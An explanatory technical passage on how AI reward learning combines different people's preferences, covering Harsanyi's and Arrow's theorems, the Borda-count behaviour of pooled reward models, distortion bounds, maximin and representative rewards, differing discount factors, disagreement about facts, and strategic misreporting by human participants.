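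A coin toss shows how formulas other than addition can fail. Suppose one plan is worth 1 to Ana and 0 to Ben, another is worth 0 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and a compromise is worth 0.5 to each. Tossing a coin between the first two plans is also worth 0.5 to each. Ana and Ben are both indifferent between the toss and the compromise, so the robot has to be indifferent as well. If it multiplied their rewards, both outcomes of the toss would be worth 0, and so would the toss, but the compromise would be worth 0.25. If it added them, the toss and the compromise would both be worth 1.

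The theorem does not determine the weights. Multiplying Ben's scores by ten and dividing his weight by ten gives the same combined reward, so choosing weights raises the same problem as choosing a scale for each person's scores. A weight can be negative unless the designer adds a rule that the robot must side with a person when nobody else objects. Pitis omits this rule so that the robot can act against the wishes of a sociopath when everyone else is indifferent.

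One can also reject the conditions. With equal weights, the sum is the same for Ana's plan, Ben's plan and the coin toss. Anyone who thinks the toss is fairer than letting Ana win has to reject the independence axiom for the group.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, from 1951, is about rankings rather than scores. It applies to two or more people and three or more options. No rule for turning people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

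- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings and always produces a complete and transitive group ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

Majority voting does not always produce a transitive ranking. Suppose three people rank cleaning times from best to worst, with Eva choosing morning, afternoon, evening, Farid choosing afternoon, evening, morning, and Gita choosing evening, morning, afternoon. Two of the three prefer the morning to the afternoon, two prefer the afternoon to the evening, and two prefer the evening to the morning.

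Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out adding rewards, because a sum also uses how strongly people prefer one option to another. But this information only helps if people's scores are comparable. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains if each person reports scores on a private scale. In the night-cleaning example, unit range builds each person's scale from their own scores, so the night option can change the group's ranking of the afternoon and the evening.

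### Pooled reward models as voting rules

Developers who train a pooled reward model are aggregating preferences, even if they don't intend to. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users score a short answer at 0.6 and a long one at 0.4, while the other 40% score the short answer at 0 and the long one at 1. If these scores are comparable across users, the short answer averages 0.36 and the long one 0.64. But if all users always pick the answer they score higher, the short answer wins 60% of the comparisons, and the pooled model puts it ahead by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

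*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a case where this could do harm. A chatbot that helps students with college applications is trained on users' feedback. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which supports students from low-income families. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but does much more harm to those who need the money.

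Inconsistent choices reduce the problem, because people make fewer mistakes when they care more. With β = 1, the majority picks the short answer only 55% of the time, while the minority picks the long one 73% of the time. The long answer then wins 56% of all comparisons. The short answer wins only if β is above about 8.

With more than two options, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled model ranks them by their Borda count, a long-established voting rule. In their version, an option's Borda count is the average probability that a person prefers it to another option. The reason is that at the best fit, each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

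Σ_b sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a over b)

The left side grows with r(a), so an option that wins more often overall must have a higher score. The result assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to score each option separately.

The Borda count violates Arrow's condition that the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Suppose users see a short answer, a long one and a rambling one. The majority ranks them short, long, rambling, and the minority ranks them long, rambling, short.

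| Answer | Wins against short | Wins against long | Wins against rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The long answer now comes first, although nobody has changed their preference between the short and long answers. So what a chatbot learns can depend on which answers its developers happened to include.

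Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover how options rank by people's average scores from anonymous comparisons, however many it has. The pooled ranking does match the ranking by average score if people's individual deviations follow the same distribution for every option. The Borda count also gives extreme scores less influence than an average does. That hurts the students who need the grant, but the researchers note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

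They suggest making disagreement visible by training a model that gives each response a range of scores. They tested this on data in which some labellers had judged responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25.1% of the time. A version of the new model that judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range did so 13.4% of the time, but it was slightly less accurate than the standard model at recognising helpful answers (66.2%, compared with 68.2%). The disagreement came from two sets of instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how the method handles differences in personal taste.

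### How much welfare can be lost?

Gölz and colleagues measure the cost of aggregation by its distortion:

distortion = best achievable average score / average score achieved

For the short and long answers, the distortion is 0.64/0.36 = 1.8. The researchers look for the worst case over all possible populations. Every user has scores between 0 and 1 and follows the usual choice model with the same β. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

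D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

A voting rule called maximal lotteries achieves this limit. The pooled model does worse. With three or more options, its worst-case distortion is greater than D but at most D², and for large β it is at least about β, which is twice D.

| β | Maximal lotteries (D) | Upper bound for the pooled model (D²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
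| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For example, suppose β = 10 and about 5% of users score answer X at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 95% score X at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Every answer then wins half of its comparisons, so the data don't distinguish X from the others, even though X's average score is 0.048, five times that of any other answer. The loss arises because nobody can pick an answer more than 100% of the time. The minority's preference is 100 times as strong as the majority's, but its choices differ from an even split by only 20 times as much (50 percentage points against 2.5).

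The pooled model can do much worse when the language model has to stay close to its starting point, as in RLHF. The distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, people mostly compare answers A and B with a third answer, C, which the language model can hardly ever produce. The fitted rewards predict the comparisons with C well but are wrong about A against B, and the language model almost always has to produce one of those two. It is still an open question how bad the distortion gets when people compare answers drawn from the language model itself.

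These are worst cases, not estimates for real users. They also assume that people's scores share a scale and that everyone is equally consistent, so they don't solve the problem of comparing Ana with Ben.

### Four ways to combine rewards

To compare the main rules, we add a medium-length answer that both groups score at 0.5 and leave out the rambling one. For the table, we assume that scores are comparable and that users always pick the answer they score higher.

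| Rule | Answer | Majority's score | Minority's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, weighted by group size | Long | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Protecting the worst-off group | Medium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Maximal lotteries | Short | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Two representative rewards | Short for the majority, long for the minority | 0.6 | 1 | 0.76 |

The weighted sum depends on how each person's scores are scaled. If a designer rescales everyone's scores to span a range of 1, the majority's gap of 0.2 becomes 1, and the short answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

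The maximin rule, which protects the worst-off group, also depends on the zero point. Subtracting 0.6 from every majority score would not change the majority's choices, but the rule would then pick the short answer. A reward fitted to choices has no natural zero, so it can't be used alone to tell which group is worse off.

The maximal lotteries rule treats the choice of an answer as a game between two players. Each player picks an answer, and the payoff is the margin by which users prefer it to the other player's answer. The rule uses the best mixed strategy, which may be a single answer or a set of probabilities over several answers. With β = 10, users in the example prefer short answers to long ones, long to medium, and medium to short, which forms a cycle. The rule then gives short and long answers about 40% of the time each, and medium ones about 20%. A pooled model trained on the same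 comparisons would always pick the long answer. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same game to language models that have to stay near their starting point, and Gölz and colleagues prove that it keeps the distortion limit D under this constraint.

Representative rewards avoid the conflict by giving each group its own answer. This works for a chatbot, but not for Ana and Ben's kitchen, where everyone has to share the same cleaning time.

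### Experiments with worst-off groups

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply the maximin rule to language models. They sort users into groups by their choices and fit a reward to each group. At every training step, they find the group with the lowest expected reward and train the language model to raise that group's reward. *MPO* (2025) relates this to the weighted sum. Minimising the sum over its possible weights gives the maximin objective, because the least favourable weights put all the weight on the worst-off group.

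In a small test, 80% of the artificial users wanted movie reviews with a positive tone and 20% wanted short ones. A language model trained with a pooled reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the maximin version wrote short, positive ones. Compromise was easy in this case because the two preferences were compatible.

In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users. The table shows how often the pooled reward model predicted each group's choices, and how often GPT-4 preferred the trained language model's answers to the original model's.

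| Training (ratio of group A to group B) | Prediction, A | Prediction, B | Win rate, A | Win rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Maximin | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the harm to group B. If the test had the same mix of users as training, overall accuracy would be 68.6% at 1:1 and 68.9% at 10:1.

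Maximin gave group B the best result without hurting group A. The same pattern appeared with two other pairs of groups, but each win rate comes from only 50 prompts. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the users behind the maximin rewards as evenly split, so the 1:1 row seems the fairest comparison. In that row, the advantage for group B is 8 points instead of 15.

### Experiments with representative rewards

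Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a practical reason to limit the number of rewards in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*. In the United States, a powered exoskeleton for medical use needs software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Repeating that work for every user's personal policy would be a heavy burden, but a manufacturer might manage it for three.

The method sorts users into a fixed number of groups and trains one reward and one policy for each group. The researchers tested it with 30 simulated users on four simulated walking robots. Each user labelled 50 or 100 short clips as good or bad, according to personal weights on features such as posture and energy use. The researchers measured the users' average score, the average for the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which for a given average is lower when scores are more unequal.

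With three or five representative rewards, the method did better than both pooled and individual rewards on all three measures for all four robots. The advantage largely remained when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate human mistakes. They think individual rewards did worse because each user supplied too few labels to train a separate reward.

Large inequalities remained for some robots. Averaged over versions with two, three and five rewards, users of the four-legged "Ant" robot scored 0.468, but the worst-off 30% scored only 0.165. The reported figures also contain an error. One variant for this robot has a geometric mean (0.421) above its ordinary mean (0.413), which is impossible. The simulated users' scores shared a scale by design, and Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and robots to future work.

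### When people discount the future differently

A weighted sum with fixed weights also causes problems if one person is more patient than another. Pitis gives an example with two aims, play and work, which could belong to one person or to two. Suppose Ana wants the robot to play with the children, which is worth 0.5 per day to her, and her discount factor is 0.5. Ben wants it to repair the house, which is worth 0.3 per day to him, and his discount factor is 0.9.

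| Plan | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the robot will make the same calculation and play again, so it will keep putting off the repairs and end up with the worst plan in the table.

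When the robot plans today, it weights Ben's wishes relative to Ana's 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as heavily for tomorrow as for today. The factor is 1.8² = 3.24 for the day after tomorrow and about 19 for five days ahead. A robot that starts each day with equal weights therefore acts against its own earlier plan. No single fixed discount factor can solve this, because it would have to equal both Ana's 0.5 and Ben's 0.9.

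Pitis proves that the problem is general. If people's discount factors can differ, no combined reward based only on the original states can meet Harsanyi's conditions and also be dynamically consistent, meaning that tomorrow the robot still prefers what it planned today. (The proof also requires that the rule works for any set of preferences and that everyone's preferences have some influence.)

The solution is for the robot to remember a weight for each person and multiply it by that person's discount factor after each step. After one day of play, Ana's weight is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.9. Another day of play is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68 and starting the repairs is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the robot starts the repairs.

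This keeps the robot to its plan, but Ana may not be happy with it. In five days she will want the robot to play just as much as she wants it to now, but her relative weight will have fallen to about a nineteenth of what it is now. Pitis proposes two compromises. The robot can reset the weights at regular intervals, which in this example means one day of play per interval. Or it can gradually mix the original weights back in, so that old plans lose their influence. Both give up some consistency to take people's later preferences into account.

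### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) drop this assumption and look for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning policies that can't be changed to make one person better off without making another worse off.

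In the cleaning example, Ana might think the chance of rain tomorrow is 80%, while Ben thinks it is 20%. Cleaning in the afternoon is worth 0.6 to each. Under a plan to clean in the morning if it rains and in the evening if it doesn't, each expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so both prefer this bet to the afternoon compromise. A robot with equal fixed weights would choose the afternoon whatever the forecast.

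*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) had already derived two features of Pareto-optimal policies for such people. The robot must judge what is good for each person by that person's own beliefs, and over time it must give more weight to the person whose beliefs better predict what it observes. If it rains, the robot multiplies Ana's weight by 0.8 and Ben's by 0.2, which makes the ratio 4 to 1. The morning then scores 4, the afternoon 3 and the evening 1, so Ana wins the bet.

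Pitis objects that such a bet can leave people worse off when the robot is better informed than they are. If the robot knows that the chance of rain is 50%, it knows the bet is worth only 0.5 to each of them, which is less than the afternoon is worth. Ana and Ben agree to the bet only because both have the odds wrong. The robot should surely show them a good forecast before it lets them bet. The shifting weights are more useful for disagreements that nobody can settle in advance.

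### When people answer strategically

All these rules can also give people a reason to misstate their preferences. When the choices were short, long and rambling answers, the pooled model ranked the long answer first. If the majority claims to prefer the rambling answer to the long one, the long answer's average falls from 70% to 40%, and the short answer wins with 60%.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that also works for weighted features. Suppose Ana cares only about the mug's distance from the laptop, and Ben only about its distance from himself. One route scores 0.5 on both distances. Another scores 0.75 on distance from the laptop and 0 on distance from Ben.

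| Ana's stated weights | Sum for the balanced route | Sum for the other route | Ana's true score for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (honest) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 and −1 (false) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If Ana pretends to want the mug close to Ben, she cancels out his preference and gets the route she prefers. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misstating their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing methods, including maximin, are not strategyproof. In the worst case, a single dishonest participant can make the result of one method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody really cares about.

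Strategyproof methods can also perform poorly. With k participants, such a method may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average, which is 10% for ten people. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, according to which a voting rule that nobody can game either always follows the same voter or only chooses between the same two options.

The researchers avoid this limit by adding assumptions. Their method estimates each person's feature weights and takes the median for each feature. If three people's weights for distance from the laptop are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the mean and median are both 0.5. If the third person instead claims a weight of 10, the mean rises to 3.6 but the median stays at 0.5. The method also allows for uncertainty by picking the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible estimates. It is approximately strategyproof if the reward is a weighted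 sum of known features and the agent's policies can vary each feature independently. The possible gain from lying then shrinks as people answer more questions.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that the result approaches the best possible average as the numbers of people and answers grow. Their proof relies on the median settling near the mean, which may not happen when a minority feels strongly. In the example with short and long answers, 60% of users have a weight of −0.2 on length and 40% have a weight of 1. The mean is 0.28, which favours long answers, but the median is −0.2, which favours short ones. Using the median protects the majority from people who exaggerate, but it also disregards preferences that really are that strong.
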